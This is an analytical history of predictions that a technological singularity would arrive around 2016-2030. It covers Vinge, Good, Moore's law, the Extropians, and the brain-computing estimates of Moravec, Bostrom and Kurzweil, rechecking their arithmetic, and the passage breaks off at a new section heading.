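# Predictions of a technological singularity around 2016 to 2020 from computing and nanotechnology trends, and the critique of them

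## The singularity, nanotechnology and how a computing curve becomes a date

A technological singularity is the creation of intelligence greater than human, after which progress would go beyond what people could predict. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the term that meaning in an influential 1993 essay. Over the next dozen years or so, a small group of writers, many of whom knew one another from two internet mailing lists, tried to predict when it would happen, and many of their dates fell in the 2010s or 2020s. They usually extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match an estimate of the human brain's. Many also expected molecular nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of objects atom by atom with molecular machines, to make the singularity happen sooner.

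### Vinge's word and Good's argument

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, named four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human mind. The first three depend on better computer hardware, which had improved along a steady curve for decades, so Vinge used that curve to estimate a date. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of an approaching singularity in human affairs, but Vinge thought he meant ordinary progress rather than the creation of superhuman minds. Without such minds, Vinge wrote, we would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

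Vinge later reduced the idea to two points in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), an email exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, Hal Finney and others. The first is that superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues for some more years. The second is that once it exists, progress will be harder to understand than any past advance. Hanson, who had pressed him on timing, concluded with some exasperation that Vinge's opinions about how soon and how fast were not part of the concept. That seems right, so anyone who wants a date needs further premises.

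Other writers have used "singularity" to mean different things. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings and found three main groups: accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. A date derived from a curve for one of these does not necessarily apply to the others.

The intelligence explosion is the oldest of the three arguments, at least in its explicit form, and comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and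 human intelligence would fall far behind. In *The Singularity*, written much later, the philosopher David Chalmers credits Good with setting out the basic argument.

This reasoning infers a consequence from a capability without using a curve, and it leaves open both when the first such machine arrives and how long each round of redesign takes. Good judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but he did not get that date by extrapolation. He also thought speed alone would not be enough. Computers might gain a millionfold speed advantage over the brain's pulses, but he suspected they would still have to be "ultraparallel", with a great many operations going on at once. He thought their designers would also need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. Much of the later dispute about dates is about this need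 for understanding.

### Moore's law and the assembler

The curve came from the chip industry. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), Gordon Moore, then director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, looked at how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible. The number was about 50 at the time and had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. He plotted the number of components at the lowest cost per component, not the speed of computers or what people could do with them.

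Ten years later, by then at Intel, Moore (1975) broke the curve down into its sources of growth in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. Complexity had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32. The remaining factor of roughly 100 came from what he called circuit and device cleverness, meaning layouts that wasted less of the surface. The first two could continue, but the third had almost run out, with perhaps a factor of four left, so Moore slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. He predicted the slowdown by examining each source of growth separately, whereas singularity forecasters mostly extrapolated the overall curve.

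They also used a looser version of Moore's law, which Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, states roughly as computing power doubling every eighteen months to two years. To date the singularity, they usually used computing power per dollar, which was looser still. Not everyone accepted the step from component counts to useful computing power. When Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on AI who later published several singularity dates of his own, put the doubling time at two years, Eugene Leitl (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, replied "Not true." He objected that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data, was hardly rising. He expected a jump when massively parallel machines became common, then a stall when chip lithography reached its limits, then a wait for nanotechnology.

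In these predictions, nanotechnology meant building with assemblers. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) proposed the assembler as a molecular machine that could make a wide range of structures, including copies of itself, and his *Nanosystems* (1992) gave a more technical analysis. The word now also covers a large field of materials research. Bostrom noted that by 2005 governments and companies were spending billions of dollars on nanotechnology, but little of it on anything like what Drexler had proposed.

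Forecasters of the singularity cared about assemblers mainly because of what they might do for computers. Enthusiasts spoke of computers millions of times denser and faster than those of the 1990s, and of desktop factories that could copy themselves in hours. A millionfold gain equals about twenty doublings, or forty years of progress at two years per doubling. If assemblers delivered that gain in one step, the hardware for a brain would exist as soon as they did, regardless of the extrapolated curve. A forecaster who believed in early assemblers therefore had two possible dates and used the earlier one.

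### The Extropians and SL4

The people who combined these ideas met mostly online. Max More and Tom Morrow launched the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992, using the name as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. According to Bostrom, the Institute's most important product was perhaps the Extropians mailing list, where many people first came across transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Sandberg, Hanson and Finney were regulars. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) described the list's members as extremely intelligent people "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock", and reported a repeated complaint that they spent too little time on what to do now.

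SL4 was a later and more specialised list. Its first message dates from 6 February 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community*. The initials stand for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale Yudkowsky devised to rank the technologies a person can contemplate without fright or blind enthusiasm. Level zero is the modern world, level three is nanotechnology or human-equivalent AI, and level four is the singularity, according to Nanotechnology Now's summary. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky told newcomers that the list usually preferred advanced topics to repeating the basics.

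### The formula

Most of the dates that came out of this milieu, whatever the prose around them, fit one line of arithmetic:

**date = starting year + doubling time × log₂(brain estimate ÷ present computing power) + software lag**

Dividing a brain's computing power by that of present computers gives the factor by which the computers fall short. The base-2 logarithm of that factor is the number of doublings needed to close the gap, which is about ten for a factor of a thousand. Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time gives the number of years.

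The value of *present computing power* depends on which computer is meant. *Singularity FAQ for Dummies (2005)*, a blog page, puts the brain at 10^14 operations per second and notes that some supercomputers had already reached that figure in 2005, which would make the date 2005. A PlayStation 3 processor, which the page credits with 10^12, had one per cent of the target. It was 6.6 doublings short, which at two years each gives 2018. The page itself gives 2020, so its estimate was evidently based on something closer to household hardware.

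The *brain estimate*, or brain-equivalent computing power, is the number of operations per second a computer would need to match a brain. Forecasters estimated it in several ways, with results that differ by large factors. Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil made the best-known attempts. The estimate has to be in the same unit as the computer's figure, which is difficult. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, thought that none of the ordinary measures of processor speed quite suited the brain, and suggested counting synapse operations instead.

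The formula multiplies the number of doublings by the *doubling time*, so an error in the doubling time shifts the date more when the gap is wider. Ten doublings take 20 years at two years each and 15 years at eighteen months each, a difference of five years. With twenty doublings, the difference is ten years. The formula also treats the doubling time as constant, but Moore had found that it changed.

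*Software lag* is the time between having enough hardware for human-level AI and having programs that use it. Forecasters left out this term more often than any other, which amounts to setting it at zero. Vinge was a partial exception, because he expected the software to take many false starts, so that self-aware machines would appear only after hardware had become "substantially more powerful" than the brain. He did not say how much more powerful. If computing power doubles every two years, hardware ten times as powerful as the brain would imply a lag of between six and seven years, and hardware a hundred times as powerful would imply about thirteen.

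Forecasters also commonly left out any margin of error. They typically entered one number for each term and read off one year, although errors in the inputs can shift the result by decades.

### An example from the Extropy Institute

The Institute's list of frequently asked questions shows the whole procedure in a few sentences. The surviving copy, *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* (Krieger, Forste and colleagues), includes edits up to 2011, but its figures date from 1998. In its calculation, the brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with 1,000 synapses and a peak firing rate of 1,000 times a second, which gives a "raw bit rate" of 10^17 bits per second. A 300 MHz chip that handles 64 bits in each cycle processes 1.9 × 10^10 bits per second. The brain's rate is about five million times higher.

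The FAQ, however, compares the brain with about 100 complete PCs rather than one chip, because that is how many the cost of hiring one engineer would buy. It therefore takes 2 × 10^12 bits per second as the computer's figure, which shrinks the gap to a factor of 50,000, or 15.6 doublings. At two years per doubling, the gap closes in 31 years, around 2029. (The FAQ rounds up to sixteen doublings and 32 years.) At eighteen months per doubling, a pace that the edited copy reports for 1993 to 1997, it closes in a little over 23 years, around 2021.

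The predicted date depends heavily on the use of an engineer's salary in the comparison. Comparing the brain with a single PC would have made the gap 22.3 doublings and the date about 2043 at the slower pace, or 2031 at the faster. Using the salary is defensible, since an employer deciding between a person and a machine compares costs. But it is an economic assumption, not a fact about brains or chips, and it makes the date thirteen years earlier at the slower pace.

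Krieger and colleagues write that the most common guess for the "near edge" of the singularity is about 2035, and they offer the trend in computers as the strongest argument for the timing. The arithmetic, however, gives 2029 or 2030. Their FAQ makes no allowance for software that would explain the gap of five or six years, so 2035 seems more likely to be a conventional guess than a result of the calculation. *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* also mentions 2035 as a date that people sometimes gave, expecting AI and nanotechnology both to be in full force by then. The FAQ adds that Drexler was reportedly predicting that nanotechnology would bring on the singularity much sooner.

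The calculation and the guess may also not concern the same event. The FAQ defines the singularity as the time when technological progress is fastest, before physical limits slow it down. This is the steep middle of an S-curve, in which growth looks exponential at first and then levels off. The FAQ gives Vinge's definition separately, as a different one. The calculation yields a more modest result than either definition, namely that after about 32 years the total of human and computer "brain-power" will "begin to take a rapid jump upward".

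### Hardware, software and runaway

With the software lag set to zero, the formula gives only the date when computers at a chosen price reach a chosen estimate of the brain's computing power. Programs that think are a second event, and a runaway in which those programs design better ones is a third. The vocabulary of the time made the three easy to confuse, though several people inside the movement saw the difference. The *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)* held that software power was the key to AI, and that with the right software, the only level of computing power worth asking about was the one at which a rapid takeoff became possible. *Singularity FAQ for Dummies* doubted that speed would be enough, but called for different hardware, a three-dimensional neural network that could rewire itself, built with nanotechnology.

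The third event has its own timescale. Damien Broderick, an Australian science-fiction writer and cultural theorist, assumed in *Excerpts from The Spike* that a human-level machine in charge of its own development would become superhuman in "the blink of an eye", historically speaking. In a model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, which Sandberg works through, the speed of this step depends heavily on spending. The model starts when machines reach roughly human ability at computer science. From then on, spending on AI adds machines to the research community, and the larger the community, the faster computing power per dollar doubles. With an initial doubling time of four years, the equations reach infinity in under five years at the highest of three spending levels. At a tenth of that spending it takes about eleven years, and at a hundredth more than twenty-one, so a forecast with the right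 date for human-level machines could still be wrong about the runaway by two decades.

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) later reviewed the evidence for human-level AI before 2100 separately from the evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow it. Writers in the 1990s often gave a single year for everything. Such a year is not even a strict lower bound, because Vinge allowed that someone might find the right program early and run it on hardware weaker than a brain, producing a human-equivalent mind that ran slowly, though he called this possibility farfetched.

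## Vernor Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030

Vinge wrote his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* as a paper for a March 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. The abstract opens with the forecast: "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." Vinge expected the human era to end shortly afterwards. In the body of the paper, he wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

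### Four routes that share a need for hardware

In his 1993 essay, Vinge said that three of his four routes depended on better hardware: AI, computer networks, and close links between people and computers. In notes he added in 2003, he said that the fourth route, biological improvement of the brain, also depended on it, "although in an indirect way". He didn't explain the link, but he presumably meant that biologists need computers to analyse their data.

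This common dependence weakens Vinge's argument that the number of routes is a reason for confidence. In a later talk, *The Technological Singularity* (2010), he called the breadth of the research one of the strongest arguments that the singularity would happen. Suppose each of four routes has an even chance of success. If the routes are independent, the chance that all four fail is one in sixteen. But if they all need hardware to keep improving, and there is an even chance that it will stall, the chance that all four fail is at least one in two.

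Only the pure AI route requires a machine that does the work of a whole brain. The other three start with human brains and add to them. Vinge thought this approach was "a much easier road" because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. The internet was advancing fastest of the projects he listed, and he suggested that it might bring about the singularity first. These three routes have no obvious threshold of computing power, so the usual formula can't be used to predict when they would lead to a singularity.

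Vinge did not use the formula. He cited the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* for the hardware trend, but the paper contains no doubling time and no calculation that yields 2005 or 2030.

### Why he gave a range

Vinge named calendar years in response to Charles Platt, another science-fiction writer, who had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. Someone who predicts an event "in thirty years" and repeats the prediction every year can never be wrong, and Vinge wanted to avoid this "relative-time ambiguity". Platt's complaint still has supporters, including the economist John Quiggin, who gave *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026) the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away".

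The 2005 to 2030 range doesn't quite match the other figures in the paper. The paper's thirty-year figure, counted from 1993, gives 2023, seven years before the window closes. Elsewhere in the paper, Vinge wrote that he would be more comfortable viewing these events from a thousand years away instead of twenty, which suggests a date of about 2013. The middle of the window, 2017 or 2018, falls between these two dates.

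Vinge gave no probabilities. When he wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, he could have meant that he had one chance in five of being wrong, or one in fifty. That statement also covers only the timing of the singularity, and he discussed separately whether it would happen at all. Even so, he was more careful than the forecasters who gave a single year.

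Vinge dismissed government opposition as a cause of delay. He thought that governments could not stop progress towards superhuman intelligence even if all of them feared it, because each advance in automation gives too great a competitive advantage. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith largely agrees, but thinks that sufficiently frightened governments could slow progress. In his rough illustration, halving the pace of AI progress would move an intelligence explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. A delay of that size could push the event outside Vinge's window.

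### The disagreement of August 1992

Vinge knew that experts disagreed widely about the hardware. His evidence was the workshop "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", which Thinking Machines Corporation held on 24–26 August 1992. Danny Hillis had cofounded the company in 1982 to build an artificial intelligence. The company failed, but according to MIT Technology Review's *Thinking Machines* (2006), its Connection Machine showed that parallel processing, in which many processors work on a problem at once, was practical. Vinge learned about the workshop through a personal communication from Kurt Thearling, so the paper gives only a second-hand summary, without a count of votes.

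The participants generally agreed that minds could exist outside biological tissue and that algorithms were central to minds. They disagreed about how much raw computing power a brain has. One minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of it. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, in which case the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion.

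The table uses the formula, starting from 1992, to turn the two minority views into dates, which Vinge did not do. The majority thought in years, so for them the table gives the gap that their estimate implies.

| View of the brain's lead over the largest computers | Doublings needed | Parity at 18 months per doubling | Parity at two years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most a factor of 1,000 | up to 10 | by 2007 | by 2012 |
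| 10 to 40 years (a factor of about 100 to 100 million at the faster pace, 32 to 1 million at the slower) | 7 to 27, or 5 to 20 | 2002 to 2032 | 2002 to 2032 |
| As much as a factor of 10 billion | up to 33 | as late as 2042 | as late as 2058 |

The two minorities' limits are 35 years apart at the faster pace and 46 at the slower, while Vinge's window is only 25 years wide. Specialists who agreed on the philosophy and were discussing the same computers could therefore disagree by more than the width of his forecast, even if software is left out.

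The majority's range is almost the same as Vinge's, but it was a range for hardware parity with the brain. Vinge expected self-aware machines to need hardware substantially more powerful than a brain, so his dates ought to be later. If parity came in 2032, his window would close before the hardware existed. If it came in 2017, the middle of the majority's range, thirteen years would remain. At two years per doubling, computers would become about ninety times as powerful as a brain in that time, which seems a reasonable allowance for false starts. The window therefore fits the early and middle parts of the majority view, but not its late end.

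For a gap of ten orders of magnitude, the formula gives a later date, but Vinge concluded that "we might never see a Singularity".

### His case against himself

His reason was that the hardware curve might not continue for so long. As chips become more complex, engineers need better tools to design them. Vinge feared that if computers remained far less capable than brains, engineers would be unable to automate enough of this work, and hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. In the formula, the chip industry's doubling time does not depend on AI. On Vinge's argument, the doublings continue only if machines take over more and more of the intellectual work of design, so anyone who extrapolates the curve already assumes some of the progress it is supposed to predict.

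Vinge described the result as a golden age that would also be "an end of progress". Signal processing might be superb, but no machine would ever "wake up". The biologist Gunther Stent had predicted a similar future in 1969 and accepted that superhuman intelligence would overturn his prediction.

Ten years later Vinge thought he had missed the strongest objection. People might get all the raw computing power they needed and still fail to organise the parts into something that behaved in a superhuman way. They would attempt larger and larger software projects, and software engineering would not be up to the job. Nor would they learn enough from biology to "teach" a machine or grow one as an embryo grows. In 1993 he had treated software mainly as a source of delay. In the 2003 notes it had become a possible permanent obstacle, and he summed it up in a "semi-whimsical" rule, Murphy's Counterpoint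 to Moore's Law. It holds that the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system rises in proportion to the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, meaning its speed, bandwidth and memory capacity. As a formula:

**maximum software effectiveness = k × log₁₀(hardware effectiveness)**

Here k is an unknown constant. Multiplying the hardware by a thousand adds 3 to its logarithm and so adds 3k to the software limit, however good the hardware was at the start. If the hardware starts at 1,000 units, the software limit is 3k. The first thousandfold gain doubles the limit to 6k, the next raises it by half to 9k, and the one after that raises it by a third to 12k.

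At two years per doubling, each of those gains takes about twenty years. Hardware would keep growing exponentially while the best possible software improved linearly, by 3k every twenty years. Doubling from 3k to 6k would take twenty years, and doubling again to 12k would take forty.

The rule allows for superhuman software, because a logarithm has no upper limit. It doesn't give a date, since Vinge specified no value for k and no unit for effectiveness, and he offered no data to support the rule. If the limit stood at 6k and a superhuman program needed 7k, another tenfold gain in hardware would be enough, and that takes less than seven years. The rule is a stronger argument against runaway improvement. Machines that made their own hardware a thousand times better would get the same fixed improvement in software as from the previous thousandfold gain, so each round would add a smaller percentage.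 The current dispute is similar, since in Smith's account the outcome depends on whether AI's skill at finding new ideas grows faster than the difficulty of finding them.

In 1993, Vinge had made a related distinction between "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind that runs very fast, and "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight, even after a thousand years of experience. He thought strong superhumanity was the better guide to the world after the singularity. A curve of computing power shows how fast a machine can run, which bears most directly on weak superhumanity.

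### From one forecast to several scenarios

In his 2003 notes, Vinge wrote that the range of 2005 to 2030 still seemed reasonable, but he did not redo any calculation. He also distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", in which it takes decades, perhaps more than a century. The possibility of a soft takeoff makes the forecast harder to check, because a slow enough transition could begin inside the window and end well outside it. Even its exact beginning and end might be "a matter of debate", as he put it in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*.

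By then Vinge had also turned against the method. Speaking at USENIX, a computing conference, in April 2005, Vinge (2005) advised his audience not to trust any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", and not to accept any single grand projection. They should instead work out several credible scenarios and watch for signs of each. He gave four, and built three of them on different futures for Moore's law:

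- In "The Machines Stop", growth ends in a catastrophic collapse. Almost everything has come to depend on semiconductors, so one event that disables them, such as an electromagnetic pulse, could bring down the whole system.
- In "Legacy Software Forever", growth levels off. Murphy's Counterpoint holds, huge software projects fail, and the physics and materials research that supports better chips falters as well.
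- In "The Technological Singularity", growth continues for at least long enough to produce successors to humanity.
- "Ubiquitous Law Enforcement" doesn't correspond to a hardware curve. It needs only a few more years of better hardware, plus what he called spectacular and malignant improvements in software.

He still considered the singularity the most likely non-disastrous outcome. This claim is weaker than it may sound, because he did not compare the singularity with disasters or estimate how likely they were.

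In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), he described how software failures could stop progress in hardware. In his scenario, companies launch ambitious projects to exploit faster machines, and the projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers then have little reason to buy more advanced hardware, so manufacturers slow their improvement schedules. Moore's law fails even though engineers may not have reached any physical barrier. Materials research also stagnates, partly because scientists lack new generations of computers.

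In this scenario nobody builds general assemblers either, because Vinge counted them among the advances that might need something like AI to succeed. Many singularity forecasters instead expected assemblers to come first and supply the hardware for AI. If Vinge was right, nanotechnology could not bring about the singularity once AI software had failed. He set one scene in 2040, in which elderly nerds wander around their old-folks homes asking where the singularity is.

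In July 2010, when friends were asking Vinge whether the singularity was on schedule, he again kept to his window of 2005 to 2030. The largest computers had reached petaflops, a thousand trillion calculations a second, and he judged that hardware was still following Moravec's curve. This was a fair check of the hardware, but it could not show whether software would keep up.

Vinge died in 2024, and as of December 2026 his window has four years left. Some people believe the singularity has already happened. In July, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity," according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Shivam's *AI singularity explained* quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's objection to Altman's claim: "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." In November, Elon Musk welcomed the world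 to the singularity after an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that machines still could not drive a car as generally as a teenager can, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

Vinge later set a demanding test, speaking in 2007 and 2010 of creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". The AI of 2026 surpasses nearly everyone in parts of mathematics, but people still set the research agenda and supply the initial strategies (VentureBeat, *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days*, 2026). The singularity has not yet happened by that test, and Vinge would not have been surprised by its absence until after 2030.

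## Computers as powerful as a brain: Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil

Vinge took his hardware trend from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who spent decades estimating how much computing power a machine would need to match a human brain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the other well-known estimates. The three men's main figures range from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Each also gave several dates, for machines at different prices and for different achievements, so it is easy to associate a year quoted from any of them with the wrong event.

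### From the retina to the whole brain

In the early 1970s Moravec was trying to make a computer see in stereo, but his mainframe was far too slow to do it in real time. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were good enough and the field needed only theoretical breakthroughs. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he first counted the brain's switching operations and got about 10^12 per second. AI researchers, whose computers then managed 10^6, found the figure horribly pessimistic. In 1974 he estimated that an Apollo-scale effort could wire together a million of Intel's new single-chip computers in about ten years for a few billion dollars.

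Nobody tried it. For *Mind Children*, in the mid-1980s, he switched to comparing functions. The idea is to find a piece of the nervous system whose job a program can already do, see how much computing the program needs, and scale up. He chose the retina, which is easy to study and does some of the same work as robot vision. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the calculation in a form that anyone can check:

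1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image.
2. The retina handles about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching it therefore takes 10^14 instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS.

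*Mind Children* had used the same figure for the retina but scaled it by the number of neurons, which gave 10^13 operations a second, or 10 million MIPS. In his essay *The Universal Robot*, Moravec expressed this as ten thousand Cray-2 supercomputers, each equivalent to about one retina. The two estimates differ by a factor of ten, entirely because of step 4. Moravec changed the method because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

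Step 4 is also the loosest. The 1998 article gives the retina 10^8 neurons and the brain 10^11, a ratio of 1,000, which would put the brain at only 10^12 operations a second. Reaching the 1988 total would take a ratio of 10,000, and so a brain with 10^12 neurons. Comparing volumes is hardly more reliable. Moravec describes the retina as half a millimetre thick and less than a centimetre square. If it covered a full square centimetre, the brain would be 30,000 times as large as the retina. His ratio of 100,000 requires a retina with about a third of that area.

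Sandberg, writing alongside Hanson (1998) in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, doubted that such specialised tissue could represent the rest of the brain. He preferred to scale by neurons and concluded that 10^14 might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But this correction would lower the total, because it uses a smaller ratio. His separate estimate was higher. It assumed 10^8 columns of neurons in the cortex, each connected to one per cent of the others, which makes 10^14 links. At 100 spikes a second and one instruction per spike, these links need 10^16 instructions a second. Moravec replied that tissue volume is a better guide than neuron count, because evolution can make one large neuron as easily as two small ones, and that counting switching events measures activity rather than its result.

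Moravec found support for his figure in chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent at chess to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, or one thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would make the two players equal. But he had no separate measurement of that efficiency, so the chess result doesn't favour his estimate over higher or lower ones. The same match would imply an efficiency of about a third if a brain could perform 10^13 instructions per second, and about one in 30,000 if it could perform 10^17.

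### Moravec's dates

*Mind Children* projected that a supercomputer costing $10 million would perform 10^13 operations a second before 2010, and that a personal computer costing $1,000 would do the same by 2030. The price falls ten-thousandfold in twenty years, which means that it halves every eighteen months. Some later readers took 2010 as Moravec's date for human-level AI, but the projection concerns hardware. The book expected robots that reason far better than people, and see and move about as well, in half a century, or around 2038. (In 2004 Moravec remembered the price of the later machine as $10,000, and the date as 2020 or 2030.)

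In his 1998 article, Moravec raised the target tenfold, to 10^14 instructions a second, but kept roughly the same date. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s, and home computers to reach it before 2030. The fall in the cost of computing had accelerated enough to make up for the higher target. He estimated that the computing power available at a given price doubled every two years after the Second World War, every eighteen months in the 1980s and every twelve months in the late 1990s.

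Moravec did not publish his calculation, but figures in another of his articles allow a check. *Rise of the Robots* mentions Apple's new iBook, a 1999 laptop that cost $1,600 and ran at more than 500 MIPS. That is about 310 MIPS for $1,000. Matching a brain would take about 320,000 times as much, or 18.3 doublings. A $1,000 computer would reach that level in 2017 if computing power per dollar doubled every twelve months, in 2026 if it doubled every eighteen months, and in 2035 if it doubled every two years. Moravec's "before 2030" therefore requires a doubling at least every twenty months for three decades.

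Moravec thought that supercomputers would reach the figure much earlier. The largest machines of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of it, and he expected those of ten years later to be more than powerful enough. But he saw no reason to use a twenty-million-dollar machine to make "one ersatz-human" when millions of people were available for less. The predicted date therefore depends heavily on the machine price a forecaster chooses. For the price of the same computing power to fall from $10 million to $1,000 takes 13.3 doublings in computing power per dollar, or twenty years at eighteen months each, while a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by only five years.

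### Bostrom's two bounds

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, made the case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. He used Moravec's 10^14 as a lower bound on the computing power required. For the upper bound he counted the signals passing between neurons:

**10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals a second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17**

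Bostrom rounded this to 10^17 and treated each bit as one operation. The upper bound applies if a program has to simulate every neuron individually, and the lower one if it can replace groups of a thousand neurons with something simpler that does the same job. He thought the true figure could not be much higher than 10^17 but might be much lower, because large pools of neurons often fire together so that their signal can be detected above the noise.

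He started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. The lower bound was about six doublings away, and he calculated that computers would reach it in 2004 if speed doubled every twelve months, or in 2008 if it doubled every eighteen. (The formula gives early 2007 for the slower pace.) For the upper bound he gave 2015 and 2024. Those years follow from the unrounded estimate of 2.5 × 10^17, whereas 10^17 is sixteen doublings away and gives about 2014 and 2022, so he evidently rounded the estimate after working out the dates.

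Bostrom was more cautious than most about extrapolating Moore's law, which he thought had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, or past 2012. Both dates for his upper bound fall after that. He also allowed that AI researchers might get machines of this kind up to ten years later than weapons laboratories.

Bostrom's later article, *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, uses a two-year doubling time and reaches the upper estimate before 2019, although the slower pace should have made the date later. The likely explanation is IBM's Blue Gene computer, which Bostrom reported in 2000 as due around 2005 with more than 10^15 operations a second. Starting from there, reaching 10^17 takes 6.6 doublings, which gives 2018.

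In 2008, in one of several postscripts to his 1998 paper, Bostrom corrected a common misreading of it. He wrote that he had outlined a case for superintelligence by 2033 but had not meant that there was no case against it, and that he put the probability below 50 per cent.

### Kurzweil's three dates

Kurzweil's best-known dates, 2020, 2029 and 2045, refer to different events, and the first is about hardware. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which comes to 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2020. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) lowered the figure to 10^16. He thought this much was necessary to reproduce what the brain does, and that reproducing every irregularity in every neuron would take 10^19.

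The 2005 book gives two dates for this hardware. Kurzweil's general curve for $1,000 of computing reached 10^16 in 2025, but he argued for an earlier date. Chips designed for one repetitive task could give a thousand times more computing for the money, which he thought would save about eight years, and borrowing idle computers over the internet could add a further factor of 100 to 1,000. At the rate of progress he assumed, the two together would save about fourteen to sixteen years and bring the date to about 2010, but he settled on "around 2020".

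Both versions depend on very fast growth. By his count, personal computers in 2005 performed a little over 10^9 calculations a second, so 10^16 was about 23 doublings away. To get there in twenty years, performance would have to double about every ten months, faster than the fastest pace Moravec had reported. If it doubled every twelve months, computers would reach 10^16 in 2028, and if it doubled every eighteen months, in about 2040.

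The second date, for human-level AI, is about 2030, because Kurzweil expected the software to take about a decade longer than the hardware. The German computing magazine Computerwoche also lists 2030 among his forecasts as the year when machine intelligence matches human intelligence. The more familiar 2029 is the deadline of a public bet he made in 2002 that a computer would pass the Turing test.

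Kurzweil calculated that by the early 2030s, the computing the world bought in one year would equal the capacity of all human brains. He assumed spending of a trillion dollars, with each $1,000 buying at least 10^17 calculations a second, for a total of 10^26. He wrote that this "will not represent the Singularity", because it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly. He dated the singularity to 2045, when $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations a second and a year's purchases would come to a billion times all human intelligence in 2005.

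Anyone who cites 2020 as Kurzweil's date for the singularity is off by 25 years. The mistake is understandable, since most people on the Extropians list expected the singularity to follow closely on brain-equivalent hardware. The 2045 date is also the least secure of the three. It requires going from 10^17 to 10^26 for the same money, which takes thirty doublings in roughly thirteen years, or about one every five months. It also depends on the choice of a billion as the threshold, since a million would have given a date about four years earlier on the same curve.

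### Why the estimates differ

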